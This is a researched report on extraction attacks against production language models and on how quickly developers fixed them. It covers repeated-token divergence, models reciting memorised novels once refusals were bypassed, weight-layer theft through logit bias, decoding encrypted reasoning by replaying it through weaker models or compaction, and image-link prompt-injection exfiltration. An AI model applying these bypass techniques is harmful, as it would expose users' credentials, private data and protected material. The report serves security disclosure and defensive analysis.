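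The next day the engineers tried GPT-4, which the November paper had not tested. After 12,000 repetitions of a different two-token phrase, it produced twelve verses of Genesis that closely followed one modern translation, though it did not do so every time. When they asked GPT-4 directly for every version of one of those verses, they could not get the same wording. This leak was mild, because a Bible passage harms nobody's privacy and will have appeared many times in the training data, but it showed that a newer and more capable model had the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues later wrote that their attack did not work on GPT-4, which is compatible with Dropbox's result if GPT-4 resisted repeated single tokens but not repeated pairs.

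Dropbox's success also seems to contradict the earlier claim that sequences of several tokens never cause divergence. The explanation may be whether the model or the prompt supplies most of the repetitions. Nasr and colleagues mostly relied on the model to write the word over and over, after a prompt that contained it about 50 times. Dropbox put thousands of repetitions into the prompt. When its engineers instead asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-word phrase forever, the model wrote more than 10,700 tokens of it without diverging, which fits the earlier claim. If this explanation is right, the researchers correctly described one version of the attack, and the filter failed because it was based on that version alone.

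Dropbox reported its findings to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days of confidentiality and soon confirmed that both results were training-data extraction vulnerabilities. On 29 January, Dropbox found that the API rejected the repeated two-token sequence that had worked on GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also introduced a time limit for very long answers, although it did not accept Dropbox's separate report that such answers were a bug. It let Dropbox publish before the 90 days ended, and the post appeared on 19 March with a script for finding other effective sequences.

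The report was unusually easy to act on because Dropbox could identify the gap in an existing filter, and OpenAI only had to widen a rule it already had. OpenAI's acceptance of the report is also notable, because memorisation leaks fit poorly with the bounty terms the company had a few months later. Breitenbach and Wood sent the report to OpenAI's disclosure address, which those terms reserved for research on training data.

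### Was the leak fixed?

By 4 January, the first filter was blocking the published prompt, at least on the API. The leak was fixed only in the weakest sense, that the known prompt no longer worked. Within days of recording that refusal, Dropbox found another prompt that worked, so the filter did not meet the next standard, that no practical prompt works. The new prompt was closely related to the old one and required only the access that any paying developer had.

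The wider filter also stopped Dropbox's prompt, and Breitenbach and Wood do not report a way around it. But they show only one refused sequence and don't say how many others they tried. Nasr and colleagues agree in their 2025 paper that OpenAI had patched their repeated-word attack, but write that the general problem of divergence remains. They also extracted memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by fine-tuning the models through OpenAI's own service, which a filter for repeated words would not catch because the method doesn't use them.

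Neither filter could remove data from the models' weights. The first filter was already running during Dropbox's January experiment, and GPT-3.5 still reproduced memorized text once a prompt got past it. OpenAI could have altered the models separately, but neither Dropbox nor Nasr and colleagues report any sign that it did.

The filters were still worth having, because they would make bulk extraction much less attractive to anyone who didn't know another attack. The original attack extracted 10,000 passages for $200, or about two cents each. Ordinary prompting had a success rate 150 times lower, so an attacker who had to go back to it would pay roughly $3 a passage. The filters do less for a person whose phone number is in the model, because that person needs it to stay hidden from every attack.

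The filters also protected only OpenAI's customers. Breitenbach and Wood warn that repeated tokens also work on many popular open-source models. The likelihood of a leak varies between models, though. Nasr and colleagues made all 12 open models they tested diverge, but the output was hardly ever memorised text.

There is little evidence about OpenAI's later models. In October 2025, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* reported that GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word as instructed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash diverged. The test was designed mainly for Gemini and included only one small OpenAI model, and the researchers did not try to extract training data from either model. GPT-5-mini's resistance could come from different training or from a safeguard outside the model.

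## What happened when four developers were told their models could recite books?

OpenAI's filters looked for one unusual kind of prompt, but in August 2025 Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford and Yale found that some newer production models would recite long stretches of a novel when simply asked to continue it. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3. On 9 September they told all four companies what they had found and that they would publish after 90 days. The paper appeared in January 2026.

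### Asking a model to continue

Each test began with the first sentence or two of a book. The researchers split this opening in two, gave the model the first part and told it to continue exactly as the original did. They then compared the reply with the second part. If the longest run of words in common covered at least 60 per cent of the second part, they repeatedly asked the model to continue. They stopped when the model refused, wrote a phrase such as "THE END" or reached a fixed number of requests. In the main tests, they supplied none of the book beyond its opening.

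Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused it, so the researchers had to overcome those refusals first.

They tested the models on 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. As a control, they added a novel published on 31 July 2025, at least six months after the models' training data ended. No model could continue its opening, as one would expect if the other results came from memorised text. All four models also failed on one of the 13 books, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, even though it was published in 2012.

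### Counting only long passages

To avoid counting chance matches, Ahmed and colleagues used a measure they call near-verbatim recall, which includes only long passages:

near-verbatim recall = words recovered in long matching passages ÷ words in the book

A program first finds runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, in the same order. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and discards any that are still shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words. A gap must be about equally long in both texts, so that the program doesn't join unrelated sentences.

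Suppose a book has 1,000 words, and the output matches it in runs of 70, 15, 40 and 60 words. One changed word separates the 70 from the 15, and six changed words separate the 15 from the 40. The run of 60 comes much later. The program joins the 70 and 15 to make 85, then adds the 40 to make 125. It discards the 60, which is too short to count by itself. Near-verbatim recall is 125 ÷ 1,000, or 12.5 per cent, even though 185 words matched exactly.

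The measure can miss recited text that appears out of order, and it does not count paraphrase. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote its own version of the scene, with the same characters meeting the same enemies, and scored zero.

Other measures are less strict. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a paper that reported recovering up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book from models given further training. Cooper, who led the book study with Ahmed, agrees that such training can bring out memorised text and that the paper's longest matches are genuine. But the headline figure included matches as short as five words, far below the usual 50 tokens, and pooled them from output about 100 times as long as the book.

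### What the models recited

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were the most striking. The costs below cover only the requests to continue.

| Model | Complied with the plain request | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
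| Grok 3 | Yes | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Even GPT-4.1's longest passage exceeded the longest one from the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, which was perhaps 700 words.

Ahmed and colleagues also recovered at least 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The copies were imperfect. The output for *The Great Gatsby*, for instance, repeated long stretches of the novel.

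Most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. That can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words. The researchers mostly chose books they knew Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so the Harry Potter results are a poor guide to an ordinary novel.

Ahmed and colleagues explicitly decline to rank the four developers, although the table looks like a ranking. They tuned the settings separately for each model to extract as much text as they could, and mostly reported the best run. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for Harry Potter varied considerably across nine combinations of settings. A fair comparison would need a much larger study that tested every model under the same conditions.

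GPT-4.1 scored only 4 per cent because it recited text from the first chapter and then refused to continue. Much more of the book may be in its weights. The researchers extracted more when they started again at each chapter, supplying its first sentence and retrying after refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. In an early trial on ChatGPT's website, the researchers obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not reliably do through the API.

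Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 had some protection too. In early tests, Google's API sometimes stopped returning text and cited its safeguards against reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers found a configuration that mostly avoided this. Grok 3 recited *1984* until the 24th request to continue, then offered to carry on the story in a way that respected the original.

Extracting Harry Potter from Claude cost about $120 and produced a copy with mistakes, so a chatbot is a poor way to pirate a novel. Authors have more reason to care about the recitation as proof that the model contains much of the book. Courts have begun to rule on whether that matters.

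### What the developers did

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. Ahmed and colleagues mention no acknowledgement from xAI and don't describe the other three companies' replies. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the researchers found that the procedure still worked on some of the systems, but they did not name them.

If "some" means at least two, the procedure still worked on a model from at least one company that had acknowledged the report. Three months after the warning, that company had either made no fix or made one that did not stop the reported method.

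The developers had a harder task than OpenAI had faced with Dropbox's report. OpenAI could widen a filter for repeated tokens without inconveniencing many people. But users routinely ask models to continue a piece of writing, so a developer can't just block those requests. It has to recognise the book, either in the prompt or in the answer.

If the procedure had stopped working on the other systems, the report may not have been the reason. Companies often change their hosted models, which is why the team kept its main experiments within about a month. A single failed attempt might also have been an inconsistent refusal like those the researchers saw with GPT-4.1.

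xAI's apparent silence is no better as evidence. A company can fix a flaw without replying to the person who reported it, just as it can send a polite reply and change nothing. To find out which had happened, someone would have to compare Grok 3's output before and after the report, and the published account of the December test does not single out Grok.

On 29 November, the researchers noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude's own interface. This looks more like a remedy, but the model remained available for almost three more months through the API, where the reported results came from. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of retirement dates, shows that the company announced the model's retirement on 28 October, seven weeks after the report, and withdrew it from the API on 19 February 2026. By then the disclosure window had been closed for ten weeks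 and the paper was public.

Anthropic's retirement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably routine. In October 2025, an earlier version of the list, Anthropic's *model deprecations*, still described the model as active and gave its earliest possible retirement date as 19 February 2026, about a year after its release. Anthropic had given its newer models similar dates. Because this version is later than the researchers' report, it can't be used to prove that Anthropic had chosen the date before the report arrived. Still, the similar dates make it unlikely that Anthropic retired the model because of the book results, and Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones.

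Some companies that offer Claude through their own platforms set different retirement dates from Anthropic's. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) gave the data company's customers until 28 April to stop using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than two months after Anthropic removed it from its own API.

Retiring a model also does not change its weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. If it rereleased Claude 3.7 Sonnet unchanged, the model would still contain the memorised novels, and Anthropic would again depend on refusals and filters to keep them from users.

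Now that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is retired, outsiders can no longer repeat the book test on it through Anthropic's API, which makes the original finding harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. They also can't run quite the same test on the latest successors. Ahmed and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, to zero, and Anthropic's newest models don't support that setting. If one of them recited less of Harry Potter, a tester would still have to work out whether it had memorised less of the book or was only more likely to refuse to recite it.

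## Are leaks through a model's programming interface easier to close?

Some leaks depend on extra API features, such as an optional setting or data sent with the reply. Researchers have used these features to recover part of a model's weights and, in 2026, the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Such leaks ought to be easier to close than those in ordinary replies, such as when a chatbot recites a novel, because developers can't switch off replies. They can remove an optional setting or make the extra data useless outside the conversation it came from.

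### Working out a model's last layer from its answers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the layer's width, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the rest of the layer would cost less than $2,000. The final layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 131 million of 7 billion in Llama 7B.

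Before a language model chooses a token, it condenses the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, h. The final layer then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W × hidden state

W is a table of weights with one row for each token and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. Llama 7B has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so it produces 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers.

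Suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each prompt produces five scores, and every set of scores is a mixture of the same two columns of W. Once an attacker has two answers that aren't multiples of each other, any further answer is a combination of those two. In a real model, this happens after h independent answers. The attacker can therefore find the hidden width by sending many random prompts and counting the independent answers. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width. Further algebra on the same answers gives W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

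Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, and inspection showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The researchers knew of no production API that returned the full list of token scores, but many offered two options that together revealed it. One reported the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. A customer could raise any token's score enough to place it among the most likely, read its probability, correct for the increase, and repeat this for the rest of the vocabulary.

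The researchers reported the attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and to several that were not. They obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. Carlini and colleagues credit the changes with preventing the attack or making it more expensive. Their paper also includes an attack on a stricter kind of API that accepts biases but returns no probabilities, so hiding the probabilities would not be enough. It is therefore unclear whether the companies closed the leak or only made the attack more expensive.

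A developer could go further and drop both options. That would be a loss for customers who rely on them and for anyone who uses token probabilities to measure memorisation. The change would also come too late for models whose width is already known.

### One key for every customer

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers usually hide this text, partly because competitors could train their own models on it, which is called distillation. But an API often keeps no record of a conversation, so the customer's software has to send the whole history back with each request. Developers therefore encrypt the reasoning before giving it to the customer and decrypt it when it comes back.

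The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) spent a weekend testing these blocks and described the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He could not read the blocks, and the API rejected any he altered. But OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted an unaltered block in a different conversation, even on a different account. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number on one account, and the number then appeared on another account where nobody had mentioned it.

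Green got little further. When he told a model not to reveal something, it mostly complied, even after he moved the block to a new conversation. He reported his results to both companies through their bug bounties. By his account, OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and his scripts reached the company too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called Anthropic's decision reasonable, took the two replies as permission to publish, and did so on 29 May 2026.

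Anthropic's view was defensible given what Green had demonstrated. He had found a vulnerability but no serious exploit, and he admitted that he couldn't say what harm it might do. He still recommended that both companies stop accepting blocks from other conversations or accounts, on the principle that a vulnerability should be fixed before someone exploits it.

Others soon sought the same material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the first observed activity to the first week of July, about five weeks after Green's post. The operators manipulated interactions with the models to get at the protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, though CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026)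 reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. The timing does not prove that the operators had read Green's post.

### Passwords in other people's logs

In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) supplied the exploit Green had lacked. A company's strongest models are trained not to reveal their reasoning, but its cheaper models often have weaker defences. The researchers took a block from a strong model, gave it to a weaker model from the same company and prompted that model to copy out the contents. This worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though not for every pair of models. For instance, blocks from Claude Fable 5 did not work with any other Claude model, and blocks from the GPT-5.6 series worked only within that series.

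The researchers had no original reasoning to compare with their copies, so they compared each copy's length with the API's token count for the original. In a companion post for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report that the typical copy matched that count, and that 82 to 89 per cent of copies were within 5 per cent of it. A model that was making the text up would be unlikely to match so often, although a matching length does not guarantee the right words. The copies also contained working details that the official summaries left out.

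The attack also exposed people who had never tried to extract anything. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including encrypted blocks that the developers can't read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these sessions from the public sites GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to an account.

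Much of the personal information belonged to invented people, because some of the logs came from tests in which an agent acts for a fictional customer. The credentials are more worrying because sessions by real users yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. A language model sorted the items, so some may be misclassified. Only 0.3 per cent of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but 4.9 per cent of the sessions had at least one such block.

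Of 704 sensitive items from real sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. In some cases the model may have drawn on memory of earlier chats, and in others the user may have removed the items from the visible text before sharing it. Asking an agent to remove sensitive items could also cause a leak. When a user asked GPT-5.2 Codex to prepare a project for publication, the model listed in its hidden reasoning the keys it had to remove.

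The secrets were in the encrypted blocks, which the models made readable, and not in anything the models memorised in training. Anyone who has copied a published log still needs the developer's servers to decode it, so the developer can make every copy unreadable by retiring the old key. Panfilov and colleagues recommend this, although it would also prevent customers from resuming old sessions. Developers cannot do the same for memorised text in weights that people have already downloaded.

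Retiring the key doesn't help if someone has already decoded the block. The companion post therefore advises users to treat any secret in a shared log as compromised, which in practice means changing the password.

### The August fix and the feature it missed

Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings to the three developers, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the model providers acknowledged the report. The researchers had run their tests in early July, and by August their attacks no longer worked. They got a much better response than Green did for essentially the same weakness. Their report included recovered passwords and readable copies of the companies' hidden reasoning.

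Accounts of the fix differ. In their companion post, Panfilov and colleagues describe tighter checks on the blocks, such as tying each one to the conversation and model that produced it. Xint, a security company, found a narrower fix at OpenAI. Becker (2026) reports in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* that the August change only stopped customers from passing reasoning to a different model.

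Xint got round OpenAI's check for a change of model by using compaction. According to OpenAI's documentation, this feature shortens a long conversation while preserving what the model needs for later turns, and the API returns the result as an encrypted item. A model has to read the conversation, including the hidden reasoning, to compact it. Xint had GPT-5.6 Sol compact its own reasoning, so the check found no change of model. The customer could also give instructions for the compaction, and Xint used them to keep the reasoning intact. The new encrypted item was still portable, and two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, repeated its contents in plain text.

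Xint removed the original task from the conversation before compacting it, so that the model could not solve the problem again and present the result as its earlier reasoning. This also helps clarify what OpenAI changed in August. If each block had been tied to the exact conversation before it, removing the task should have made the block invalid. Becker's description therefore seems more accurate for OpenAI, while the broader description may fit Anthropic or Google.

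Xint found the flaw in August, the same month it confirmed that the earlier attack had stopped working. OpenAI confirmed the new flaw, deployed a fix on 23 October and paid $6,000. Xint published its findings three days later. OpenAI did not publicly describe the fix (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*), so outsiders could not tell whether it blocked this use of compaction or made all encrypted items less portable.

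The payment also contrasts with the treatment of memorised text. Hidden reasoning fits the "proprietary information" that OpenAI's safety bounty covers, but the bounty does not list training-data extraction.

More is known about the defences OpenAI announced on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises them. The API now ties protected reasoning to the messages before it, and drops the reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message. That would have defeated the step in which Xint removed the task. Classifiers also check whether the instructions a model sends to other software contain its reasoning.

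In OpenAI's tests, attacks on reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The 54.0 per cent rate is striking because GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models in the August paper. DoNews' machine-written brief *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

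These large reductions matter most against distillation, which requires large amounts of extracted reasoning. An attacker who wants one password could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts would succeed about 63 per cent of the time, although OpenAI might well ban the account first.

### How close to the root can a developer get?

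The obvious remedy is to bind each block to its account, conversation and model, and to reject it anywhere else. Binding a block to an account is simple, and Panfilov and colleagues say it would completely stop strangers from decoding other people's logs. Binding it to a conversation is harder, because a strict check would get in the way of customers who have good reasons to shorten a conversation, start two branches from the same point or switch to a cheaper model halfway through.

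Panfilov and colleagues propose a looser check. Each block would carry a tag calculated from the account, the session and the block before it. Leaving out the random values that they add for security, the tag is

tag = H(account, session, H(previous block))

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. The server would recalculate the tag and reject any block in the wrong place. To allow compaction, it would require only that the surviving blocks be in the right order. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still replay an entire conversation in order and ask a compliant model to copy out the reasoning. Their scheme would make this more work, because a single block would no longer be enough.

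Whatever form of binding the developer uses, a model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so encryption doesn't protect that reasoning if someone can get the model to repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best and recommend training models to refuse such requests. The developer is then relying on the model's trained habits again, as it does when a model has memorised a book.

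The developer could instead keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a reference number. This removes the encrypted block, but it requires storage and doesn't suit customers who pay for a service that retains none of their data. The model would also still read the reasoning, so a later request might extract it. Deleting the reasoning after each reply would leave nothing for later requests to extract. Some providers already offer this, but the model then can't refer back to its earlier reasoning.

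Even deletion would not close another leak that Green reported alongside the replay problem. He asked a model to think longer if a secret had one value than if it had another. He could then work out the secret from the length of the hidden reasoning, or just from the time the reply took. He recovered an eight-bit secret this way in an experiment of 80 trials. Better encryption would not help, because the leak comes from the amount of reasoning, not its content.

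A developer could also stop hiding the reasoning. O'Shei argues that customers pay for it and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. Publishing the reasoning would leave nothing to extract, and people could see the passwords in a log before sharing it. But publishing it would also give competitors the training material that the encryption is meant to protect, and could reveal harmful details that a model had considered but left out of its answer.

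So a developer can close an interface leak at its root mainly when it is willing to give up the feature. Even if it keeps the feature, it knows exactly what it is trying to hide in each conversation, so a filter can compare the reply with the hidden reasoning itself. A filter for memorised text has to recognise passages from an enormous training collection. A server can also apply the same rule to a misplaced block every time, whereas a model's refusals can be inconsistent.

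OpenAI's August fix failed in much the same way as its first filter for repeated tokens, which had missed repeated pairs. Both times, the company blocked the reported method but left a similar one open. But an API has a limited number of features that handle encrypted reasoning, so its developer can list them and test each one, which nobody can do for all the prompts that might make a model recite a book.

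## How long do researchers wait, and how long do fixes take?

Ahmed and colleagues gave four developers 90 days before publishing their results on memorised books, and OpenAI asked Dropbox to wait just as long. The 90-day period comes from ordinary software security, and Ahmed and colleagues cite the policy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used products.

### Where the 90 days come from

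For more than a decade, the researchers who later formed Project Zero let vendors decide when a flaw became public. Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore began publishing the technical details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had a fix.

Vendors mostly met the 90-day deadline. By February 2015 they had fixed 154 of the flaws Project Zero had reported, 85 per cent of them within 90 days, according to Google (2015). That count left out unfixed flaws. A fuller count from July 2025 covers 2,131 flaws, of which Project Zero had published 95, or 4.5 per cent, without a fix. The later count includes fixes that arrived during a 14-day grace period, which the team introduced in 2015 for vendors who were nearly ready. About one flaw in eight since then has needed the extra time, so 90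 days was tight for many vendors.

From 2021, if a vendor released a fix in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, for example, a fix on day 47 leads to publication on day 77, and a fix on day 83 leads to publication on day 113. In July 2025, the team also began a trial in which it announced, within about a week, that it had reported a flaw, without explaining how the flaw worked.

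On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped both the grace period and the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that details now appear exactly 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed. The window shrinks to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Until February, the new rule gives vendors who fix flaws quickly more time before publication. Details of a flaw fixed on day 47 now appear on day 90 instead of day 77, while details of one fixed on day 83 appear 23 days earlier than under the old rule.

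CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, has used a shorter window for much longer. It announced in October 2000 that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. Unlike Project Zero, which publishes its own discoveries, CERT/CC passes on other people's reports, negotiates with the vendors and doesn't publish everything it receives. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows more time for flaws that require changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system, and less for flaws that attackers are already using. CERT/CC considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

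Other organisations allow more time. The security company VulnCheck gives vendors 120 days under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026. Ninety days is common, and some researchers call it the standard, but it is one of several conventions.

### The deadlines OpenAI and Anthropic set for others

Both companies now use their models to find flaws in other people's software, so they also have policies for the reports they send. Anthropic currently gives vendors 90 days. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor that is making progress may get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days, with a possible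 seven more if it is working on a fix. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, the company generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no timetable for publication. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unreachable or has not acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect people. OpenAI can therefore suit the date to the flaw, but a vendor who receives a report can't tell how long it has before publication.

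Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer people who report flaws in their products the same terms they use when reporting flaws to others. Anthropic will soon expect others to deal with a serious flaw within 30 days, but its own rules set no date after which outside researchers may publish without permission. OpenAI reserves the right to publish when a vendor is too slow, but its 2024 bounty terms required researchers to wait for its approval. OpenAI generally stays out of bug bounties when it reports flaws to others, so it avoids such terms. Researchers can also report outside the bounties and set their own publication date, as Ahmed and colleagues did.

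Anthropic has also found its own deadline hard to keep, probably because its models are currently finding flaws much faster than volunteers can repair them. In November 2026 it acknowledged that it had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers of those projects 30 more days. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Many of the reports were probably recent, and some may be false alarms, because 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. The eventual share of patched flaws should therefore be higher.

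### How long the documented cases took

The table gives the dates for six leaks from AI products, with days counted from when each leak was reported. The third column shows when outsiders first noticed a change, so the developer may have acted earlier.

| Leak | Reported | First mitigation seen | Published | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image links in ChatGPT | Early 2023 | December 2023 (8 to 11 months) | 2023 | Unfixed or partly fixed |
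| Repeated word, ChatGPT | 30 August 2023 | About day 90 on the website; between days 57 and 127 on the API | 28 November 2023 (day 90) | Blocked for some testers only |
| Repeated pairs of tokens, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 24 January 2024 | 29 January 2024 (day 5) | 19 March 2024 (day 55) | Tested sequence blocked |
| Memorised books, four developers | 9 September 2025 | None identified | 6 January 2026 (day 119) | Still worked on some systems on day 91 |
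| OpenAI's log viewer | 17 November 2025 | None recorded; OpenAI reopened the report on day 66 | Before OpenAI confirmed the flaw | Report rejected |
| Hidden reasoning through compaction, OpenAI | August 2026 or later | 23 October 2026 (day 83 at most) | 26 October 2026 (day 86 at most) | Fixed, by an undisclosed method |

The log viewer and the image links expose a user's own data, not memorised training data. A developer can block both leaks with ordinary code, but that doesn't always make the fix faster, as the image links show.

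The attack on ChatGPT worked like the one PromptArmor later used on the log viewer. Hidden instructions made the model put private data in an image link, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security blog's author, who found the flaw, describes emailing OpenAI about it in early 2023 and finding little interest in fixing it. The author also told Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw. In May 2023 Microsoft added an instruction that generally stopped browsers from loading such images. OpenAI introduced its first check in December. Microsoft therefore took at most about five months to deal with the flaw, while OpenAI left it open for at least eight.

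OpenAI's check for safe addresses was also incomplete. The company had not added it to the Mac and iPhone apps, and the author found ways around it and presented some at a conference in 2024. Around August 2025, OpenAI strengthened the check. ChatGPT now opens an address freely only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found it or the user has typed it in. An address that the model has just generated to carry someone's data should fail the check.

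An attacker could still get around this by setting up 36 ordinary web pages, one for each letter and digit, and waiting for the crawler to index them. Hidden instructions would then tell the model to open the pages in the order that spells out a secret. The attack is awkward because browsers store pages they have already fetched and requests can arrive out of order, but the author still considers small leaks straightforward. Depending on what counts as a fix, this one took about eight months, took more than two years, or has not arrived yet.

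### Is there a typical interval?

The time to the first visible mitigation ranges from five days to most of a year, and two of the six cases have no mitigation on record, so an average would be misleading. Leaving out those two would make developers look faster than they were, because one of them, the books case, is among the leaks that stayed open longest. Recording it as fixed in 91 days would also be wrong, because day 91 is when the researchers last checked.

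The five-day result should be read with the most caution. Breitenbach and Wood saw a new filter that quickly because OpenAI only had to widen an existing one. A developer that did much more, spending six months to remove the memorised text, would look far slower in the table.

We can also learn little about Google or xAI from the table, because five of the six leaks concern OpenAI alone and the sixth includes it. The cases weren't chosen at random either. A cooperative developer can make publication easier, as OpenAI did when it released Dropbox early, while people who sign Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement may never be able to describe what they found. This probably skews the public record towards disclosures that went well. But some researchers, like PromptArmor, publish because their private report failed, which skews it the other way.

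Better data would look like Project Zero's record of ordinary software flaws, which lists when the team reported each flaw and when the vendor fixed it. By 3 November 2026, vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws on that year's list, in a median of 42 days. Another 50 were still open, and six of these were past the deadline. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

The 42-day median covers only flaws that vendors had finished fixing, so it favours quick fixes. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard statistical technique, includes the open flaws by counting each as a wait that lasted at least until the list's last update. Applied to these 107 reports, it raises the median from 42 to about 70 days. This estimate is rough because Project Zero often reports flaws in batches, and one delay at Apple can affect ten of them at once.

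Such a correction cannot work for only six cases with different kinds of fix. The extraction cases come from separate papers and blog posts instead of a register like Project Zero's, and the public CVE catalogue rarely includes such flaws.

A developer that already has a suitable filter can block a known prompt within a week, but developers can also leave a simple attack working after three months. The end of a 90-day window doesn't mean anyone has fixed the flaw, because researchers choose the window before they know what a fix would involve.

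### Should the date be fixed in advance?

Project Zero argues for a deadline because a vendor that thinks only the finder knows about a flaw otherwise has little reason to hurry. The team found that one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over a seven-year period, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. PromptArmor's experience supports this, since OpenAI confirmed the log-viewer flaw only after the findings were public. CERT/CC adds that without an orderly way to publish, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public on their own to force the vendor to act.

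Project Zero's argument that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help also applies poorly to language models. Project Zero reasons that a typical flaw is one step in a longer attack, and that turning it into a working exploit takes skill and money. But an extraction prompt is often the whole attack. Once Nasr and colleagues published theirs, journalists could try it by typing a sentence into ChatGPT. Project Zero notes that opportunistic attackers prefer flaws that need little further work.

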